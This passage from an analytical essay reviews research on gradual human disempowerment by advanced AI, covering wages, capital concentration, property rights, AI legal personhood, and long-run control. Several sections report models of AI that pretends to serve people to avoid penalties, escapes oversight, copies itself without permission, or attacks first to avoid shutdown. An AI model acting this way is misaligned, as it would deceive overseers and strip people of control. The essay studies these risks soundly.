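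Labour's share of income therefore falls towards zero even though wages do not. If replacing all human workers would take H units of computing power, and computers supply Q units, labour's share is at most H / (Q + H). That limit is 10% when computers supply nine times as much as people, and 1% when they supply 99 times as much. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those figures, 8 billion people supply 8,000 to 8 million times as much as computers. If computing power doubled every year, computers would match people in 13 to 23 years.

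Restrepo also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. This argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford either. The model also leaves out the cost of supervising people, which Duvenaud expects to make many of them unemployable. Even if total wages don't fall, some workers would earn much less, since wages can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that required their skill.

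Most income would go to the owners of computing power. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. He writes that if half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in the AI economy "we would not be missed." People might live well, but they could not gain much by striking, so their influence would depend on what they owned and on the law.

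### Who would own the economy

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) argues that he was probably wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Until now, capital has needed workers. Extra hammers are of little use without people to swing them, so as capital accumulated, its returns fell and wages rose. Once machines can replace workers, this check on inequality disappears. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when that happened, especially those who saved the most.

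The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country's incomes is 0.63. For ownership of listed shares in America it is probably well over 0.9, and about 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Poorer Americans keep much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little value from automation. Automation would also deprive poor countries of their main way of catching up, which is to combine cheap labour with imported machines.

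Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that labour's share falls to zero only under extreme conditions. Either machines must be perfect substitutes for people at everything, or capital must grow without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its return stays high enough forever to cover what savers demand and the wear on the machines. Rapid progress makes this harder because it makes older machines obsolete. Labour's share might therefore fall a long way and then stop. In that case, Albrecht thinks a tax on capital would hurt workers because they would have fewer machines to work with.

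Restrepo's result does not settle this disagreement, because it comes from a model in which computing power grows without limit. But people could lose a lot of bargaining power long before labour's share reached zero.

Trammell and Patel's spiral of widening inequality also depends on some people saving more or earning higher returns than others. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a version of the argument in which everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly as it was.

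In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz doubts that inequality would matter much by itself. Someone with a long, comfortable life might not mind that another person owned the Andromeda galaxy, and in a world that rich, a very small tax could support everybody. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* estimates that American billionaires would have to become about 70,000 times richer before giving away 1% of their wealth could provide everyone on Earth with the equivalent of $500,000. That would take 16 doublings, which would last a few years if the economy doubled every few months but about 375 years at 3% growth.

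Mowshowitz is more troubled by Trammell and Patel's assumptions that people would remain the main owners and that whoever had power would respect their property. *Dos Capital* quotes Yudkowsky, who compares relying on property law against superintelligence to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. This is a good objection if AI is misaligned, but if AI obeys its owners, the danger comes from other owners, the state and changes in ownership over time.

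### The owner who reinvests

Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests all of it and the second spends half, so the second fortune grows by only 5% a year.

| Years | First owner | Second owner | Second owner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| 25 | $10.8 million | $3.4 million | 24% |
| 50 | $117 million | $11.5 million | 9% |
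| 100 | $13.8 billion | $132 million | 1% |

The second owner is never poor, and after 50 years can spend more than $570,000 a year. But someone with 9% of the total has much less say over the economy than someone with half.

Patient savers have not taken over the world so far. Christiano says in *Machine intelligence and capital* that this is because people are the most important resource, and nobody can control the next generation. Heirs also spend what their grandparents saved. But an AI manager could stick to the same plan for centuries, and the AI that did the work would be property that savers could buy.

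If AI runs the first firm and people own it, people still own everything on paper. But the firm keeps its lead only if its owners take nothing out. If they pay themselves half the profit, a rival that pays out nothing will outgrow the firm, and a manager they have told to maximise growth will advise against the payments. The owners may end up afraid to take money out of an enormous firm.

Owners may also find an AI-run firm hard to direct. Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that managers already know so much more than investors that ownership mainly protects against the worst abuses. An AI manager would know still more. Owners could keep real power if they were able to replace the AI manager with an independent system and willing to accept slower growth.

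People lose much more if the first firm belongs to the AI itself. With no human owners to pay, it could reinvest everything, and the AI would own 91% after 50 years. Even if it started with 1% of the world's capital while people owned the rest, it would own half after about 99 years at these rates.

Beren expects something like this to happen because no owner captures all the value of a new technology. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, they have about 37% of that share left after a hundred rounds. In the Industrial Revolution, gradual losses like these moved wealth from landowners to manufacturers, but the manufacturers were people. AI could gain in the same way only if it could keep what it earned, so the outcome depends heavily on whether the law lets it own property.

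A tax could also stop the second owner's share from falling. In the example, taking about 4.5% of the first owner's capital each year would slow its growth to 5%. Trammell and Patel favour taxing capital progressively, and consider making the rich spend a minimum share of their wealth. Both measures would work best if countries cooperated, because capital can move abroad. At a 5% return, an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country takes around a decade to have twice as much capital there as at home. At a 100% return, it takes a year. Higher returns would therefore make gaps in the tax system matter more and give governments less time to close them.

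### Whether rights last without bargaining power

These taxes need a government that still answers to its voters. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive without workers' economic power, because people might still be able to do enough harm that rulers would have to listen to them. They compare this to exercise, which people once got from their work and now get at the gym. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected in a comment on their essay that an engineered virus threatens people more than it threatens a state that runs on computers. Rulers would also have a reason to shrink or confine a population that could make one. The objection seems right, which leaves open whether people can keep their rights when they have little power of any kind.

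Some people without political power keep their property. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote. A government that seized their money would lose the benefits of their trade. But being useful does not always protect people's property. Salib and Goldstein also cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism, although this badly damaged Portugal's trade.

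Like Duvenaud's oil states, Kuwait hardly needs its people's taxes, because around 90% of its government revenue comes from oil. Its 1962 constitution provides for an elected parliament, but its rulers have suspended that parliament three times, most recently in 2024, while citizens kept their free health care and public jobs. The ruling family promised to end the second suspension when it was in exile during the Iraqi occupation and badly needed support. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's highest court ruled that this was legal. Alaskans could still vote the governor out, a power Kuwaitis did not have over their emir.

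Property rights have proved weakest when the property became valuable to someone stronger. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, but prospectors found gold there and the United States took the land in 1877. The courts eventually recognised the Sioux's right, but it took a century and they awarded money instead of control of the land. The Supreme Court upheld the award of more than $100 million in 1980, and the Sioux have refused it because they want the land back.

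The Osage in Oklahoma kept their rights to oil and became some of the richest people in the world in the 1920s. The government then decided that many of them were not competent to handle the money and had white guardians appointed to control their spending. Some guardians stole from them, and other people murdered dozens of Osage to inherit their shares. The Osage as a group have never lost the oil rights, but for years many of them could not decide how to use what they owned. If AI systems managed people's property, the owners could be in a similar position, even if nobody robbed them.

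Other cases count against the idea that rights depend on economic power. Black farm workers were essential to Louisiana's economy, yet new voting rules cut the number of registered Black voters there from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 5,000 in 1900. Americans with severe disabilities had little economic power when Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act in 1990. They won it through protest, with help from relatives and from politicians who had disabilities themselves. The people enforcing the law could imagine needing its protection, but an AI, or a small group that commanded AI, might not.

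Beren's main example, like one of Duvenaud's, is the landed aristocracy, which lost its dominance within one or two centuries, peacefully in many countries. Some British families still have large estates, but the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. A commenter on Beren's essay adds that aristocrats were never a single class with one common interest. The same is true of people as a whole. An individual owner may do very well by giving AI more authority, even if people in general end up with less.

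In most of these cases, a formal right lasted when its holders could influence the people who enforced it, or when those people had their own reasons to uphold it. Citizens of an automated country would therefore need control over its police, army and courts as well as shares in its companies.

### Whether AI should have legal rights

Legal systems already treat many things as persons, including companies, a river in New Zealand and temples in India. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that most countries could give AI legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. A company's decisions can be traced to people, whereas an AI system's may be opaque even to its makers. Idaho and Utah have passed laws denying AI legal personhood.

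The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs Be People Too?* describes the argument that legal personality would settle who is responsible when AI causes unintended harm. Chesterman thinks it could make responsibility less clear. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. AI also doesn't need legal personality to do business, since the law already accepts contracts that software makes for people and companies.

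Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI rights to keep humans safe. They consider misaligned AI that can plan and is strong enough to fight. Its owners have a reason to switch it off, so it has a reason to attack first. In their invented figures, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do, but a side that attacks alone gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the race between two states. If AI could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, the two sides could trade instead. Each trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking, and an attack would end the trading.

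The result depends on patience. If each side values every trade just 0.06% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 5,000, so more trades cannot make up the difference. The model also assumes that the prize for attacking stays the same, although that prize might grow as people and AI become richer. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict. But neither group could do everything better than the other, whereas advanced AI might do everything better than people.

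They accept that the plan fails if people have nothing to offer. But AI might hire people even for work it could do better itself, much as a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour may pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that would take the lawyer half an hour. AI short of chips could gain from hiring people, because people do not need chips. AI short of energy would do better to take the energy that keeps people alive.

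On the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argued that AI systems with property would come to rely on the property system and so have a reason to protect it. Mowshowitz replied that AI systems could work together to take people's property while respecting one another's. The history of the Black Hills supports Mowshowitz, since American settlers' property stayed secure after the government took the land from the Sioux.

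Even if these rights kept the peace, they could reduce people's control. AI that owned property and had no human owners to pay could reinvest everything, like the first owner in the example. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI any right to improve or copy itself, which might slow this down, but they aim to keep people safe rather than in charge. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* presents power-sharing between people and AI as a good outcome. Someone who wants people to keep control would accept it only if the alternative was a fight that people might lose. If AI obeyed its owners, there would be no fight to avoid, and giving it property would surrender control for little benefit.

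Refusing AI these rights would not be enough if it could use people as fronts. The Philippines has had this problem with foreign investors. Its constitution reserves land for citizens and for companies that are at least 60% Filipino-owned, so some foreigners have bought land in a citizen's name. Since 1936, the country's Anti-Dummy Law has punished citizens who act as fronts, and it restricts foreigners' role in managing the businesses it protects. A similar law for AI would also have to cover management, because an owner who signs whatever the AI proposes is effectively a front. That would forbid the most profitable way to run a company, so the owners the law was meant to protect might ask for its repeal.

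## Where such a world leads over the long run

Suppose AI keeps advancing for centuries while people's abilities stay as they are now. A treaty that either side can leave, or a tax that a later parliament can repeal, might get a country through a difficult decade but is unlikely to last that long. The long-run outcome depends a lot on whether powers still compete with one another, and on whether anything can stop those who gain by removing people from decisions.

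### Many rival powers

If no authority can restrain everyone, the powers that grow fastest will end up with most of the resources, whatever their founders wanted. Nick Bostrom's "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004) contrasts beings that spend part of their time on things worth having for their own sake, such as art, jokes and friendship, with beings that put everything into multiplying. The second kind would eventually crowd out the first. In one of the paper's scenarios, minds hand over one mental function after another to more efficient programs, until the civilisation is technologically advanced but nobody in it experiences anything.

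In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith said he thinks human workers certainly cannot compete in the long run, and that keeping them important to the economy would take massive constraints on competition. But human values might still compete. Parents can hire a guard for their children without being good at guarding themselves. Similarly, people could own AI that works and fights as well as any rival's, and use what it gains for human purposes.

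This requires that people can copy any strategy a rival uses, which Paul Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption. Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt it. People have frail bodies to protect, they may refuse to lie or exploit others, and they may stop to think when a rival does not. His hardest case is a "locust-like" power that wants only to grow and consume. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which nobody with another use for the galaxy would do. Two ordinary rivals could agree to go more slowly because both lose from the waste, but a locust would have no reason to agree. A company that never pays its human owners has a milder form of the same advantage.

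How much people would lose depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence. A commenter on the talk gave about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space. If it does, people could keep what they had, even if locusts took much of the rest.

Others doubt that competition is so destructive. *Earth a Status Report*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, criticises Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" for offering no empirical or theoretical proof that competition will force our descendants to give up everything they value. That is a fair criticism of the most extreme version of the argument. Carlsmith himself points out that locusts would need spaceships and great intelligence, and might therefore be conscious. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge says that people have little idea what a world of many AIs would be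 like. But people could lose control in such a world long before they lost everything they value, so the worry about gradual disempowerment needs much less proof than Alexander's fear does.

### What natural selection would do to AI

People would keep more influence if the AI systems that served them spread faster than those that did not. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, examines when this would happen. In their model, AI systems compete for computing power. Each copy either uses some of its resources to provide a service to people or spends them all on making more copies. Providing the service counts as aligned behaviour, whatever the system's motives. Occasionally a failure hits every copy in a family of systems at once, for instance because they share faulty software. People then decide which copies to repair.

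Serving people then works like insurance. It slows a family's growth in normal times but helps the family recover after a failure. If people repair only the copies that served them, and AI cannot repair itself, the most successful families serve people in a share of cases equal to

f = p / c,

or always, if this comes to more than 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each AI generation, which lasts from a few months to a year. If p is 2% and c is 10%, the share is 20%. A family that served people more often would grow too slowly between failures, and one that served them less often would lose too much in each failure.

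This incentive disappears early as AI becomes more independent. In the same example, selection favours AI that provides no service at all once AI can repair itself about a fifth as well as people can. Growth in the number of copies can have the same effect on its own if AI has some ability to repair itself, because people have to spread their help over more copies.

People can also punish AI that doesn't serve them by refusing to run it or denying it chips. In Lo and Zhao's example, a system loses 10% of its growth by serving people, 15% by pretending to serve them, and 20% by escaping their control. Inspectors misjudge one honest system in ten, whether it serves people or openly ignores them. The table shows how fast each type grows compared with a system that has no such losses and isn't punished.

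| Growth lost by systems judged not to serve people | Openly ignores people | Serves people | Pretends to serve people | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Under a light penalty, systems do better by ignoring people and accepting the punishment. A severe penalty favours pretending to serve, because inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never catch the pretenders. Real service is the best strategy only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. By the same formulas, inspectors who made half as many mistakes could use any penalty above 11% without favouring pretence, so better inspection would help more than harsher punishment. If pretending came to take as little effort as serving, no penalty would work.

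These penalties last only while people decide which systems run. Once AI can copy itself without their permission, selection favours whatever people still reward. If people then treat all systems alike, and serving people reduces a system's growth by 5%, the ratio of fully aligned systems to others falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation (50 AI generations).

The decline can also be so slow that someone who checked after thirty years might wrongly conclude that alignment had lasted. In simulations where people went on favouring systems that served them, AI still served people at least 87% of the time, on average, during the first human generation after controls ended. That figure then fell toward a level between 20% and 48%, typically taking 12 to 45 human generations to get close.

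Luck also affects the outcome. People came out ahead within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 simulations that began from the same position. In one of these, early failures held AI back while the human population grew and became better able to repair it. In another, AI had fewer early failures and grew faster, and humanity died out. In the model, an AI population that could not repair itself at all would not drive humanity to extinction, because it would decline along with the people who repaired it.

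Lo and Zhao call their thresholds "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". Their model leaves out the companies and governments that choose which systems to run, and it assumes that AI that doesn't serve people harms them. The model is most useful as a reason to keep AI dependent on people for something it needs, such as chips or repairs, and to direct that help carefully. Rival powers would find this hard, since each could gain by letting its own AI become independent.

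### One power that enforces human authority

A single power could stop this competition. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major matters within its territory, including taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could also be a moral code, if enough people followed it and favoured others who did.

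A singleton meant to keep people in charge might be an elected world government that inspects all large data centres and uses AI to look for anyone building systems outside its control. Countries and companies could still compete within those limits. The government could also change what competition rewards, for instance by taxing companies that no person directs enough that they grow no faster than companies run by people.

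Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that human societies have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to states and international organisations. His forecast is only of unity, and a singleton might not leave people in charge. The trend has sometimes reversed. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mostly because empires broke up.

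The danger of a world government, as Bostrom puts it, is that "all the eggs are in one basket". When one country adopts ruinous policies, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad world government, because there would be no other countries. It might also never fall, if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop every challenge from within.

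This government would also depend heavily on the AI that did its inspecting. If the AI reported that a city was hiding a forbidden data centre, officials would need an independent way to check before sending troops. Without one, the AI would in effect decide whom the government attacked.

Distance creates a further problem if the civilisation spreads to other stars. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years, so a colony there would wait over eight years for an answer from Earth. People on Earth could write the colony's rules in advance but could not approve its decisions. Unenhanced people would also have great difficulty living there to make the decisions themselves.

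### Values that nobody can change

One group could also use AI to make its own values permanent. *What is lock in* collects definitions of this outcome. Under one definition, a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel connects lock-in to Bostrom's idea, saying that if a single AI governs the world and its values never change, those values are locked in.

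Empires and churches have tried to fix their values forever, but their founders died and their successors reinterpreted the rules. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AI could prevent this. An institution run by AI could store a detailed description of its values without error and pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Its AI officials would not age, and if the values of one began to drift, the institution could restore it from an earlier copy. When the rules were unclear, it could consult a preserved mind that understood what the founders meant. It would also need enough economic and military power to defeat any rival. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this would be technically feasible once people can align AI, which is a separate question from whether anyone will do it.

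Copying helps because errors rarely damage most of the copies at once. Suppose an institution compares several copies of its values every year and goes with the majority, and each copy has a 1% chance of damage in a year. With three copies, the chance that most are damaged in the same year is about 0.03%. With seven, it is about one in three million. These figures assume that the copies are damaged independently. An enemy who found a flaw in all of them could still change the values at once.

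*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes one way a small group could get into this position. In this unlikely but serious scenario, human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The group would then own most of what it needed to enforce its rules. Everyone else would have lost control, but the group would keep it until it gave the AI instructions that the group could no longer change.

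People might have to make the choice early and in a hurry. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares rapid technological change to a century of ordinary change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People with so little time could approve a temporary security system and later find that it had no procedure for ending. The paper therefore recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries beforehand.

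### A protected human domain

People might keep the Earth, or part of it, while AI runs everything else. Supporters of handover sometimes offer this as a compromise, but it could also happen without a plan if people stopped expanding while AI continued.

The argument for expecting AI to leave the Earth alone is that people need very little. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a civilisation that could use all the rest would give up almost nothing by sparing the planet. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that a man with $170 billion doesn't give a stranger $77, although that is about the same share of what he has. His point is that being able to spare the Earth easily doesn't give an AI a reason to do so. The AI would have to care about people, or its makers would have to have bound it to protect them. Competition makes protection harder, since an AI that left the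 Earth alone might lose it to one that did not.

North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, shows what such protection might be like. A few dozen to a few hundred people live there and reject nearly all contact. Indian law keeps outsiders away, and the islanders decide how to live. They have no say in whether India keeps the law, and they could do little if it changed. People in a protected domain would similarly control their own institutions but not the long-run future. Their lives might be good for a very long time, and many of them might not mind lacking that control. But they would have kept much less control than the elected world government was meant to preserve.

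### How demanding permanence is

Even a very small risk builds up over centuries. If people have a 0.1% chance of losing control each year, the chance that they still have it after 1,000 years is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. After 10,000 years it is about 1 in 22,000.

If the yearly risk falls fast enough, however, they may keep control for good. When each year's risk h is small, the chance of never losing control is roughly

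P = e^−(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …),

so it stays above zero if all the yearly risks, added together for ever, come to a finite total. If the risk starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, the total is 0.2 and the chance of keeping control for good is about 82%. A slower fall may not be enough. If the risk is half the original in the second century, a third in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and people eventually lose control, though it may take a very long time.

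| Yearly risk, starting at 0.1% | Still in control after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.005% | Almost 0% |
| A half, a third, a quarter and so on in later centuries | 75% | 60% | 38% |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

When the risk halves every century, half of the total risk comes in the first century, so the early years matter most. If the risk began at 1% a year instead, the chance of keeping control for good would fall from 82% to about 13%, even if the risk still halved every century.

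The number of powers also matters. Suppose ten independent powers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of losing control of their AI. If one failure ruins them all, the chance that people are still in control after 1,000 years is about 0.005%. If failures don't spread, the chance that at least one power remains under human control is about 99%. A divided world is therefore much safer than a singleton if powers can easily defend themselves against each other's failures, and much more dangerous otherwise.

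These calculations treat any loss of control as permanent. If people instead had a chance h of losing control each year and a chance r of regaining it once lost, they would be in control for a share r / (r + h) of the time in the long run. With a 0.1% risk of loss and a 1% chance of recovery, that is about 91%. Countries have often recovered from dictatorship, but people would find it much harder to regain control from AI that could repair and copy itself without them.

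### What could make the risk fall

Some dangers might not recur once people had survived the arrival of the first superintelligence and the first years in which one state could use it to disarm another. People could also learn from small failures, as airlines have, provided no failure was too large to recover from.

The risk would also fall if AI stopped changing. Writers about the distant future often assume that technology will eventually approach the limits of physics, leaving little to invent. Carlsmith is unsure whether this is true. If it is, overseers could spend centuries studying systems that no longer changed, and progress would have ended without anyone halting it. But as long as AI keeps advancing, one of the main sources of risk will recur, because each new generation could make old methods of oversight useless.

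The copying methods that could protect an AI institution's values could also protect a law requiring people to make certain decisions, but not people's ability to make them, which each generation has to learn again. Japan's Ise Shrine shows that people can pass on a skill for a long time if they have to use it. Carpenters have rebuilt its main buildings about every twenty years since the seventh century, apart from a gap of more than a hundred years during civil wars. A government could similarly require people to periodically run a power grid or a court without AI. These exercises would cost money and would be useful only if failures had consequences.

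Inspection has a similar problem. In Lo and Zhao's model, people who check AI's behaviour are worse off for doing so, while others share the benefit, so fewer and fewer people check. If everyone benefits equally, checking eventually disappears. In the model, checking is an inherited habit, whereas a real government can pay inspectors from taxes. But voters who had seen no serious failure for 200 years might well cut the inspectors' budget.

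### Leaving later generations free to choose

Some of the surest ways to make human control of AI last would take that control away from people not yet born. A government that made every rule about AI permanent in 2100 could keep those rules in force for thousands of years. People in 2400 would not be in control, even though humans had written the rules, because they could not change them.

But if later generations can change anything, they can also give up control. Suppose each generation has a 1% chance of freely voting for an irreversible handover to AI. The chance that none has done so is about 72% after 1,000 years and 3.5% after 10,000, even if every AI system is perfectly obedient.

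A constitution could protect people's ability to choose without dictating what they choose. Germany's does something like this by letting parliament amend most of it but not abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A similar rule for AI might allow any policy that a later generation could undo. People could let AI run the hospitals for fifty years, but could not give it the power to block a vote on whether to continue.

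Thomas Jefferson made a more radical suggestion in 1789, that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years because each generation has a right to govern itself. Applied to the powers people give AI, this would work like the time limit on Utah's prescription pilot. Applying it to the limits people place on AI would be more dangerous, because every 19 years a faction or a foreign power could try to block their renewal.

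Even the German approach denies later generations one choice, that of giving up their freedom to choose. People who think a wise AI would govern better will object that this locks in a human prejudice, though a permanent handover to AI would be harder to correct. The rule must also hold when a large majority wants to repeal it, and whoever enforces it against that majority would have great power over them. If an AI enforced it, people would already have given up part of the freedom the rule was meant to protect.

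Carlsmith expects a version of this conflict in any attempt to restrain competition. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him. He concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of restraint on locust-like values, despite the risk of tyranny or stagnation. A ban on a few kinds of AI would leave later generations much freer than a complete set of permanent values would, but somebody would have to keep the list of bans short.

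### Halting or enhancing after all

Later generations might also drop one of the two conditions by halting AI progress or enhancing themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban to last only until enhanced researchers can build superintelligence safely. They write in *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* that time will probably "drag humanity into the future one way or the other". In their view, humanity will either go extinct or reach a world with things smarter than present-day people.

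Preventing enhancement for centuries would be hard. If people were free to enhance themselves, some would. A group that began with 1% of the world's wealth and grew it one percentage point a year faster than everyone else would own half of it after about 460 years. To stop this, a government would have to tax the group heavily or forbid enhancement everywhere, including for parents who wanted to protect a child from disease. A world that stays unenhanced for a thousand years may therefore need much closer control over people's private lives than one that stays unenhanced for fifty.

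If enhancement became safe and widely available, people might keep control of the future while changing themselves. This would be a success for someone who mainly wants people to decide their own future, but a loss for someone who wants that future to belong to people like those alive today.

A later halt might be easier than it looks, because people would not have to stop using AI. In the example of the banks, a government could not switch off the loan systems without halting lending, but it could leave them running and forbid anyone to train more capable ones. This would stop the gap between people and AI from widening, though it would not restore the skills people had already lost. Rival powers would need to agree on the ban, while a world government could order it. Either way, it would be possible only while people could still decide what chip factories made and what large data centres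 ran, so they would have to act before AI could build and run its own factories without them.
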